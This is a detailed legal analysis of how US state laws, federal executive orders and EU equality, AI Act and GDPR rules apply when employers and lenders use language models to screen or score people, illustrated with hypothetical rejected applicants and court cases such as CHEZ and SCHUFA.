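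Employers probably have less to fear than the Chamber suggests. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation. The legislature also gave the attorney general's office only $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a freight company in Denver uses a language model to rank 400 applicants for a dispatcher job and interviews the top 20. A 58-year-old Black woman ranks 212th.

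| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tells her | The main reasons and the model's part in the decision | The model's part in the decision |
| Correcting her data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Testing for discrimination | Yearly assessment and review | None |
| Who enforces the act | Attorney general | Attorney general |
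| Reward for complying | Presumption of reasonable care | None |

Under the new act, the company must notify her within 30 days, a change for employers that never write to the people they reject. But it no longer has to give reasons, so it has less incentive to check whether something improper affected the model's output.

She can still ask for the name of the tool, its version, its vendor, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. That information could be valuable, because Workday says most of the age collective in *Mobley* lacks this kind of evidence. The employer can withhold trade secrets but must tell her that it is doing so.

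Under the right to human review, the reviewer must consider the original evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply defer to the model. But if all 380 applicants who didn't get an interview asked for a review, at 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 95 hours. The company could plausibly argue that this isn't commercially reasonable for one vacancy. The act also doesn't require the company to keep the job open while it reconsiders.

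The company doesn't have to compare its results by race or age. But the new act requires vendors to tell employers about updates likely to change a tool's output in a way that matters for its intended use, so an employer with a validation study would know when to repeat it.

The new act covers a ranking that affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor in it. It can therefore cover a tool that falls outside Local Law 144 because the employer gives its score only 30% of the weight. The act excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review. If the model had written summaries without scores or recommendations, and this applicant's summary had left out her ten years as a dispatcher, she could have lost the interview without being entitled to any notice.

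The act also excludes general chatbots if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid this. A recruiter who pastes résumés into Grok intends to use it for such a decision, so the recruiter's employer would probably still have to notify applicants. xAI would have to give the employer documentation only if it had marketed, configured or licensed Grok for that purpose. xAI might find that harder to deny because it has described Grok as a tool for screening résumés.

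### Vendor liability in Colorado

Neither act lets the applicant sue over a missing notice. She can sue for discrimination under existing law, and neither the company's compliance with the new act nor its use of AI is a defense.

She may also be able to sue the vendor. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin had to derive vendor liability from the word "agent". Under Colorado's new act, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under state discrimination law for a decision that the tool materially influenced. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised, configured or contracted for. A vendor could reply that the act creates no new right to sue, so the plaintiff must still show that existing law reaches vendors. One reason to doubt that reading is that the sentence about developers would then add very little.

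The court divides fault between the vendor and the employer. If the applicant won $100,000 and the court found the vendor 60% at fault, she would collect $60,000 from the vendor and $40,000 from the employer. If the vendor were bankrupt, she might lose the vendor's share, because the act doesn't itself make each company liable for the whole amount. The act also voids contracts that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor can't use its standard terms to pass the whole risk to employers.

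The replacement law removes most of what xAI and the Justice Department attacked, including the duty to prevent disparate impact and the diversity exemption. xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the documentation rules, which would make the lawsuit resemble its California case. The Justice Department would have little left to challenge on equal protection grounds except Colorado's ordinary civil rights law, and challenging that law would be a much bigger case.

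### California, New Jersey, Illinois and Connecticut

California's Civil Rights Council issued AI regulations under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the law at issue in part of *Mobley*. Since October 1, 2025, the regulations have prohibited employers from using an automated-decision system that discriminates against a protected group, subject to the usual defences. A court can consider as evidence whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded to them.

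California's approach gives employers less certainty than Colorado's presumption did, because a thorough test helps an employer's case but doesn't settle it. An employer that found its model ranked older applicants lower and changed nothing has produced evidence against itself. A test of a model that the vendor has since replaced should carry little weight. The regulations also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, while the EEOC is proposing to end federal recordkeeping rules. California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act.

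New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules under the state's Law Against Discrimination in December 2025. The rules cover employment, housing and credit, whether or not the decision involves software. An employer or lender must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and a less discriminatory alternative can still defeat that defence. This test is far stricter than the rational link that the Office of Legal Counsel would accept. Applicants can sue in state court, so a New Jersey resident whom a bank refuses a car loan can bring the kind of claim that the CFPB no longer recognises.

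An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, so a cautious employer would remove addresses from résumés before a language model reads them. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. A rejected applicant can file a charge with the state and later go to court. The clause on discriminatory effects refers to "employees", and Dale Kleber lost his age claim against CareFusion because of that word. But the Illinois clause expressly covers recruitment and hiring, so an employer would struggle to argue that it leaves out applicants. The clause doesn't mention business necessity, though courts may still allow that defence by reading "discrimination" in its usual legal sense.

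Under Connecticut's SB 5 (2026), using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim. An employer therefore can't defend itself by blaming the software, but the applicant must still prove her case. The provision helps her more in a disparate impact case than in a disparate treatment case, where a court could still find that the model's preference didn't reflect anyone's motive. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut employers have also had to disclose since October 1 whether AI played a part in mass layoffs.

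### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to create a single national policy on AI and weaken state laws that conflict with it. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting (overriding with federal law) such laws. Trump used the order to set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, tell the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, and threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

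An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can override one by statute, a federal agency sometimes can by regulation, and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional. The order seeks to use all three routes. For example, it directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes AI systems change truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. That theory fits hiring badly, because ranking an applicant 212th is a judgement, and there is usually no true rank that a state law could require a model to change.

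The order targets laws about AI, so it doesn't cover ordinary civil rights statutes. Illinois's clause is vulnerable because it applies only to AI. California's regulations are also vulnerable, but if a court struck them down, the Fair Employment and Housing Act would still prohibit discrimination by a screening tool. New Jersey's disparate impact rules would be the hardest to describe as AI laws, since they apply equally to a paper test.

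The greater threat to those general laws is the earlier Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop prioritising disparate impact. It also directed the attorney general to examine whether state disparate impact rules are overridden by federal law or unconstitutional. Title VII makes it difficult to argue that federal law overrides them, because it expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. To argue that they are unconstitutional, the Justice Department could repeat its argument against Colorado's 2024 act, but the same answer would apply, because an employer can comply with New Jersey's rules by removing an irrelevant criterion from its prompt.

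## EU equality law: indirect discrimination and who must prove it

In the EU, the ban on indirect discrimination rests mainly on four directives, which each member state must put into effect through its own legislation. A rejected applicant therefore sues under national law in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret a directive. The directives put more of the burden of proof on the employer than Title VII does. But the applicant must first produce some evidence, and someone who knows only that a language model screened her has very little.

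### Four directives and a gap in lending

*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* covers race and ethnic origin, at work and in services offered to the public, such as loans. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. For sex, *Directive 2006/54/EC* covers work and *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* covers goods and services.

All four directives define discrimination almost identically. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. The employer or lender can defend the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The words "would put"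 allow a court to act on a rule's likely effect, whereas a Title VII plaintiff has to show that a practice causes a disparity.

The employment directives expressly cover selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so an older applicant in Europe can bring the kind of claim that Dale Kleber lost in the US because he did not yet work for the employer. The employer also needs a stronger justification for indirect age discrimination than in the US, where a "reasonable factor other than age" is enough. But member states may allow even direct age discrimination, such as a maximum recruitment age for a job that takes years of training, if it serves a legitimate aim.

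Until recently, EU law on lending covered little besides race and sex. A bank could turn down a 70-year-old because of her age unless national law forbade it. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023), on consumer credit, forbids conditions for granting credit that discriminate on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including religion, disability, age and language. The directive applies from November 20, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*. It does not cover mortgages or business loans.

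| Trait | Hiring | Consumer credit | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54 | Directive 2004/113 | Directive 2004/113 |
| Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78 | Directive 2023/2225 | National law, if any |

The new protection is weaker than the old one. A lender may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, so it could try to use default statistics to defend even an explicit age limit. Some such exception was unavoidable because the Charter's list also includes property, and lenders have to consider what a borrower owns. But the article doesn't distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, and it doesn't shift the burden of proof.

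### What moves the burden of proof

Under the four equality directives, a claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that none occurred. Dawson's *Proving Discrimination* traces this rule to a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss. A union had found a 6.85% gap between men's and women's average pay there, but nobody outside management could tell how the company set individual pay supplements.

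In *Danfoss*, the Court of Justice held that an employer whose pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" must prove that the system isn't discriminatory if a woman first shows that women earn less on average than men. Her comparison must cover a relatively large number of employees (ruling quoted in Sand, 2021, *Proving discrimination*). The Court reasoned that women who could see only the averages would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

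A language model that proposes starting salaries fits *Danfoss* closely, because nobody can trace a proposal to its criteria and payroll records show average pay. The ruling set no minimum pay gap, so the 1% to 3% gap in favour of men that Keita and colleagues found in their salary experiment might be enough if it showed up across hundreds of employees.

The ruling helps a rejected applicant less. She can point to an opaque system, but *Danfoss* also required a difference between groups, and she has no figures to show one. To prove indirect discrimination, she must show that other people who share her trait would also be at a disadvantage. Beale points out that the employer often holds that information and may even have to collect it.

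Galina Meister also had no statistics to support her claim. She was born in 1961, came from Russia and had a Russian engineering degree that Germany recognised. Speech Design advertised for an experienced software developer, rejected her without an interview, then advertised again and rejected her again, never giving a reason. She sued for discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person it had hired.

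In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the equality directives give a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, even if she plausibly meets the requirements of the job. But a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. In Meister's case, the German court could also consider that Speech Design never interviewed her, although it did not dispute her expertise. Meister lost when the case returned to Germany, which suggests that a refusal may carry little weight by itself.

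An applicant who knows only that an employer used a language model should therefore ask for the criteria, her own score and the results by group. Data protection law may give her separate rights to some of this. If the employer refuses, she still needs further evidence. Dawson thinks it isn't enough to show that she has a protected trait and that someone without it got the job, but that it may be enough if she was also better qualified. She might be able to establish that from the successful candidate's LinkedIn page.

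*Meister* concerned a refusal to disclose, so it doesn't cover an employer that honestly says it doesn't know why the model ranked her 212th. *Danfoss* suggests that this ignorance should still count against the employer, since the Court there held the opacity of the company's own system against it. This seems the better view, because otherwise employers would have an incentive to buy tools that nobody can explain.

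In the US, Mobley's hundred rejections got him past Workday's motion to dismiss, and he could then demand documents. Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery. A European applicant may never see the employer's records, but if the employer withholds them, a court may count the refusal toward a presumption of discrimination, a risk Workday did not face.

Once the burden of proof has shifted to the employer, it can use any lawful evidence to rebut the claim. Dawson describes a case about a Romanian football club whose best-known shareholder had said he would rather hire a junior player than a gay one. The club could answer with a written equal-treatment policy, among other things. An employer might offer its prompt as such a policy if the prompt tells the model to ignore race and sex. That is weak evidence, because the Eightfold researchers gave their models this instruction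 and still found large disparities. Good intentions are also not a defence to a claim of indirect discrimination.

### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ put the district's meters on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, where customers couldn't read them, but installed meters at 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova says she is not Roma, but she could still rely on the race directive because the practice harmed her along with her Roma neighbours. By the same logic, any resident of such a district could sue a lender whose model lowered applicants' scores for living there.

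In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how placing electricity meters high up could be either direct or indirect discrimination. It is direct if the company introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. The Bulgarian court could infer such reasons from the company's conduct. CHEZ had used the high meters only in Roma districts. In other proceedings it had blamed Roma people for most of the tampering, and it called the tampering "common knowledge" instead of proving it.

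If the Bulgarian court found no such reasons, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The disadvantage did not have to be serious or obvious, as long as it fell particularly on Roma people. CHEZ would have to prove that tampering had happened and was still a major risk, and that no less harmful method would stop it. Other electricity companies had already moved their meters back down. Even if nothing else worked as well, the Bulgarian court would have to decide whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim, and the Court of Justice indicated that it probably was. CHEZ agreed to change the height of the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

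Suppose a delivery company has managers read applications at most of its depots but uses a language model at the one in a mainly immigrant suburb. If the company says fake résumés are common there but can't show it, the situation closely resembles *CHEZ*, where an electricity company put meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district because it said tampering was common there. If the delivery company uses the same model everywhere, *CHEZ* is less help to a rejected applicant until she has some evidence of how the model treats people like her.

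### The burdens compared

If the insurer that never validated its résumé-scoring model were in Dublin, a rejected Black applicant could probably use the gap in its pass rates to shift the burden of proof to the insurer. Hiring competent claims handlers is a legitimate aim, but the insurer couldn't prove that the scores help to achieve it. After *CHEZ*, it couldn't just assert that it is common knowledge that language models are good at reading résumés.

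Suppose the insurer had validated the scores. In the US, the applicant would have to prove that the prompt with the smaller gap served the insurer about as well. In Ireland, the insurer would have to show that it needed the prompt it used, which would be hard if it had never tried another.

| Step | Title VII, established reading | EU employment directives |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Applicant proves that a practice caused it | Applicant establishes facts that allow a presumption |
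| Justification | Employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate means |
| Alternatives | Applicant proves that the employer refuses one | Employer proves that its practice is necessary |
| Final balance | None | Court weighs the harm against the aim |

The European rules are better for applicants at every step in the table, and the difference would grow if US courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII. They are less favorable on compensation. The directive on sex discrimination at work generally forbids an upper limit on compensation, but makes an exception if the employer can prove that the applicant's only loss was that it did not consider her application. Screening produces many such cases, because most of the people a model wrongly filters out would not have got the job anyway.

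### Three rulings on automated systems

National courts and equality bodies have applied these ideas to software, though none of the following cases involved a language model. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system used sex, age, native language and place of residence, but did not consider his own finances. According to the Finnish ombudsman's summary, reported by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, it counted against him that he was young and male, spoke Finnish as his first language and lived in a sparsely populated area.

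Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on March 21, 2018 (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). It found direct discrimination on several grounds and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the decision (Equinet, *Algorithms in credit scoring*). EU law on credit did not then cover age or language, so on those grounds the case depended on Finland's own statute. The case was easy in one respect, because the score openly used the traits. A lender using a language model may never enter these traits, but the model can find a birth date or a native language in the documents.

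The Italian case concerned Frank, an algorithm used by Deliveroo. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* explains that Frank scored riders on reliability and participation and let those with the highest scores choose their work sessions first. Missing a session lowered a rider's score in the same way whether the reason was laziness, a strike, a disability or a child's illness. Three unions sued, and on December 31, 2020 the court ruled that the system was discriminatory. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Workers’ Rights* (2022) classes this as indirect discrimination against riders as a group.

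The court applied equality law although the unions' main complaint was about strikes. Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* supports that decision and describes the booking system as potentially discriminatory. That description fits the directives' words "would put", since the problem was apparent from how the rule worked. Lomas's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* reports that Deliveroo said in reply that it no longer used the booking model.

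Frank harmed workers by ignoring the reasons for their absences. A language model that marks down every gap in a work history similarly harms people who were ill or caring for children. Telling the model to ignore health and family status could make this worse, because it might then disregard the explanation but still penalize the gap.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in distributing job advertisements on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements and let Facebook's algorithm choose who saw them. The algorithm showed advertisements for receptionists almost entirely to women and advertisements for mechanics mostly to men. The institute's rulings are not binding.

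The Dutch complaint was against the platform rather than the employers who advertise on it, so it raised an issue similar to the one in *Mobley*. It also resembles the dispute over Workday's Fetch feature, because someone who never sees an advertisement doesn't know he has lost anything. The directive on sex discrimination in services excludes the content of advertising, but this complaint was about who received the advertisements.

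The Finnish tribunal could look at which traits went into the score, and the Bologna court could reason from a rule that Deliveroo had written. A language model usually has no such formula or rule to examine, so a claimant has to rely on a comparison of results by group, as in the Dutch case. An ombudsman, a union or a campaign group can pay for that comparison more easily than a rejected applicant can, and such organisations brought all three cases.

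### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Lawyers have mostly treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination, since a model applies the same rule to everyone. But in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some models discriminate directly even though they never receive a protected trait. They point out that direct discrimination in European law requires no intent or bad motive. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination, but can justify direct discrimination only when it is based on age or falls under a few narrow exceptions.

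They see two ways this can happen. A criterion may be so closely tied to a trait that using one amounts to using the other, or the trait may influence the decision itself, even if the decision-maker is unaware of it.

*CHEZ* supports the argument about closely tied criteria. The Court defined a neutral criterion as one based on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". Maternity leave is clearly not neutral in this sense, because the directive on sex discrimination at work counts any less favourable treatment related to it as discrimination. If an applicant labels a résumé gap "maternity leave" and the model lowers her score for that reason, the employer can't defend the result by saying that it values continuous experience. If she leaves the gap unexplained, the same deduction is at most indirect discrimination, which the employer may try to justify, so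 an applicant can be better protected if she gives the reason.

The argument about influence is harder to apply to a model. In *CHEZ*, the Court told the national judges to infer the company's reasons from what it had done and said. A language model has no reasons in the ordinary sense, and an employer that never learned of a pattern did not adopt the model because of it. The argument could also cover too many cases, because nearly every proxy carries some information about a protected trait. If using that information always counted as direct discrimination, little would be left of indirect discrimination as a separate category. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the Court had already changed the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination.

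Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument is well supported where a matched-application test changes only a name and the score drops. The American question of whose motive counts matters much less in Europe because, as Dawson notes, an employer can discriminate even with an honourable motive. The applicant still has to show that the name served as a sign of her sex or origin, which requires testing many pairs of names.

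Dialect is a more difficult case. Suppose a Berlin employer's model gives lower scores to cover letters with phrases common among people of Turkish descent. These phrases are not equivalent to Turkish origin, since many people of Turkish descent don't use them and some other people do. The model may be reacting to ethnicity or simply to informal German. Rewriting the same letters with Bavarian features could help show which. If the Bavarian versions lose five points and the original letters lose twenty, informality can't easily explain the difference. The applicant should then be able to shift the burden of proof to the employer, who would have to prove that ethnic origin played no part.

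### Whether a statistic can decide the case

The directives let member states accept statistical evidence but set no minimum size for a disparity, and the Court of Justice hasn't settled on one either. In a 1999 case from Britain, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The Court thought the difference did not look considerable, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. In *CHEZ* it referred to "considerably greater proportions" without citing any numbers, and there were no statistics available on the district's Roma population.

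In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude from the Court's cases that no one can turn the EU test into a formula, because judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what counts as a disadvantage and how much evidence is enough. A developer therefore can't program a model to comply with the test. The paper nevertheless proposes conditional demographic disparity as a standard measure for courts to start from. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, within each set of applicants who are alike in some relevant way.

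Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen 800 men and 800 women for two kinds of job:

| Job | Men applying | Men accepted | Women applying | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Customer support | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 340 | 800 | 220 |

Women are 25% of both the accepted and the rejected engineering applicants, and 75% of both groups in customer support. Across all jobs, they are 39% of accepted applicants and 56% of rejected ones. This overall gap, which looks bad for the employer, arises because more women applied for the jobs that were harder to get.

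The same numbers could describe applicants for a single job, with people who have an unbroken work history in the first row and people with a gap in the second. The conditional disparity would still be zero, but the calculation would hide the problem, because the preference for an unbroken history is what put women at a disadvantage. Someone has to decide whether work history is a fair basis for comparison, which is much the same as deciding whether the employer can justify using it.

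Employers can fairly object that without a fixed threshold they can't be sure whether a test is lawful, and that two national courts might judge the same tool differently. But the US differs less than it seems, because American courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as binding. A fixed European threshold would also invite the weak compliance that New York's median formula allows. Wachter and colleagues make a more modest and more useful proposal, that employers routinely calculate the same figures and disclose them. A rejected applicant could then offer a court more evidence than the fact that a language model read her résumé.

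## The EU AI Act and data protection law

A rejected applicant in the EU often can't get the evidence that would shift the burden of proof to the employer. Two other EU laws may help her. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to check hiring and lending tools for bias and keep records of the results, though its main duties for these tools don't start until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already lets her ask what data a company holds about her and, in some cases, how an automated system reached its result. Neither law limits how far outcomes may differ between groups.

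### Why hiring and credit tools are high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruiting or selecting people and judging their creditworthiness. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives a reason for regulation that fits language models well: people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant.

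A system on the AI Act's high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Profiling means using people's personal data to evaluate aspects of their lives, such as their performance at work or their finances. A language model that scores résumés profiles people almost by definition.

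Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a tool that only organises résumés in a searchable database is exempt, while one that names the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. A vendor can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by splitting a ranking product into harmless-looking modules, because the draft treats the combination as one system.

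The Act therefore covers tools that fall outside New York City's audit law. An employer would still be using a high-risk system if it gave a model's score 30% of the weight or searched for candidates with a tool like Workday's Fetch. It is less clear whether the Act covers tools that generate summaries. The draft excludes tools that merely present facts but includes those whose profiles of candidates affect the shortlist. A tool whose summary omits an applicant's ten years as a dispatcher seems to belong in the second group if recruiters use the summary to choose the shortlist.

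The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI exclude lending tools that assess only companies, even where the lender also checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026).

### The duties that bear on unequal outcomes

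Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells or uses it under its own name. Suppose a vendor builds a tool that screens applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance, examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. It must also record in its technical file how it measured "potentially discriminatory impacts".

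The vendor chooses the measure and the threshold. It could compare pass rates at the cut-off its customers use, which would be a demanding test, or swap the names on a few hundred invented résumés, a test many current models would pass. Official technical standards, which are late, may narrow that choice.

The duty to examine data is hard to apply to a vendor that builds on another company's language model, because the vendor didn't choose the model's training text and usually can't inspect it. For systems developed without training a model, the Act applies its data rules only to the test data, but it isn't clear whether this provision covers a vendor that only writes prompts for someone else's model. In either case, the vendor needs test data that resemble real applicants. Assembling such data is probably a better use of its time than trying to examine the training text, since the experiments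 show how much results depend on the prompt and the job advertisement.

To compare outcomes by ethnic origin or disability, a company has to process special-category data, which the GDPR normally prohibits. Sex and age are not in this category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets both providers and deployers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.

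The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate for detecting and correcting bias. An employer has a good argument for this, because synthetic résumés can't reveal a disparity among its real applicants. The company also must not share the data with other parties, which makes it harder to hire an outside auditor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the best evidence may be gone by the time an applicant sues. The amended Act also states that the permission does not require a deployer to test anything.

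A deployer has lighter duties than a provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to a competent person who can override the output. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, whereas California's regulations require employers to keep their data for four years.

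A lender must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The assessment has to name the groups the system may affect, the harm it could do them, and what the lender will do if that harm occurs. The lender must send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act. Public employers have to do the same for hiring tools, but most private employers don't have to.

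### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The July amendments, known as the digital omnibus, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the omnibus delayed them without fixing them. The authorities' enforcement powers started in August, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but the authorities have little to enforce against a screening tool until December 2027.

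If a vendor puts a tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the European Union's amending regulation, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could launch a tool in November 2027 and still sell it to new private employers in 2030 without meeting the duties. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

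Replacing the language model inside a tool looks like a significant change, since the new model may rank the same applicants quite differently. A reworded prompt is harder to classify. The rule gives vendors a reason to keep using an old model, even though most of the newer models in the hiring experiments no longer favoured white names.

### From the model's maker to the employer

The company that trains a general-purpose language model has had duties under the Act since August 2025, mainly to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. The vendor that turns the model into a screening product, rather than the company that trained it, must test how the model treats job applicants. The amended Act requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the vendor needs, and either can be fined for breaking this rule. An employer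 that buys the product is a deployer, unless it puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it.

An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot may have far more duties under the Act than one that buys a screening product, because it may become the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission's draft treats hiring as one of its intended purposes, so the maker is the provider. Forbidding hiring in the terms of service doesn't change this if the maker's advertising encourages that use. But if the maker consistently excludes hiring, an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants may have changed its intended purpose, which would make the employer the provider.

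| What the employer does | Provider | Employer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a screening product | Vendor | Deployer |
| Substantially modifies that product | Employer | Provider and deployer |
| Ranks résumés with a chatbot marketed for any use | Chatbot's maker | Deployer |
| Ranks résumés with a chatbot whose maker excludes hiring | Probably the employer | Provider and deployer |

In the last case, a freight company with one recruiter would need its own risk management system, technical file and conformity assessment. A maker that had clearly ruled out high-risk use would not have to help the company meet these requirements.

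The employer could reply that it misused the chatbot without changing its purpose. The Act recognises misuse as a separate category, which would cover almost nothing if every forbidden use created a new provider. This is a good defence for a company whose recruiter once broke company rules, but a poor one for a company that runs its own standard prompt on every vacancy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

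### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with its own safeguards authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human review, give their view and contest the result.

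Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender turned down an applicant after a German credit agency gave the applicant a bad score. The agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had.

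The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation, because the agency wouldn't have to give her one and the lender wouldn't be able to.

The same reasoning should apply to an employer that interviews only the applicants a model ranks highest, even if a recruiter clicks the button that rejects the rest. It is less clear whether the reasoning covers an employer that treats the score as one factor among several, because the Court didn't say how strong the reliance must be.

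The ruling doesn't make every vendor a decision-maker. The credit agency calculated scores for its own business, whereas a hiring vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's instructions. The applicant would then have to hold the employer responsible. The court in *Mobley* approached a similar problem differently, by considering whether the employer had handed part of its hiring to the vendor.

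### Explaining the logic

A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the company behind the check had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough. An acceptable explanation might show how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

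An employer using a language model can do this by changing one item in the file and running the model again, as a lender can when it explains a refusal. Suppose the result shows that an applicant would have reached the cut-off without a two-year gap in her work history. If her résumé gave maternity leave as the reason for the gap, she has strong initial evidence of direct discrimination. She might also ask what would have happened under a man's name, though the ruling doesn't establish that she may choose which details the employer varies.

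The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to refuse disclosure. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosure in such cases. A vendor that treats its prompt as confidential may therefore keep it from the applicant but must still show it to the authority or court.

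### What an applicant can obtain

Under the GDPR, an applicant can request a copy of her data and normally receive it within a month. The copy should include the model's score and any summary it wrote about her, whether or not Article 22 applies. For consumer loans, the new credit directive adds a right to an explanation and human review when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives applicants a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one way, because it also applies when a person made the decision based on the system's output. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. Deployers will probably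 argue that nobody can use the right until then.

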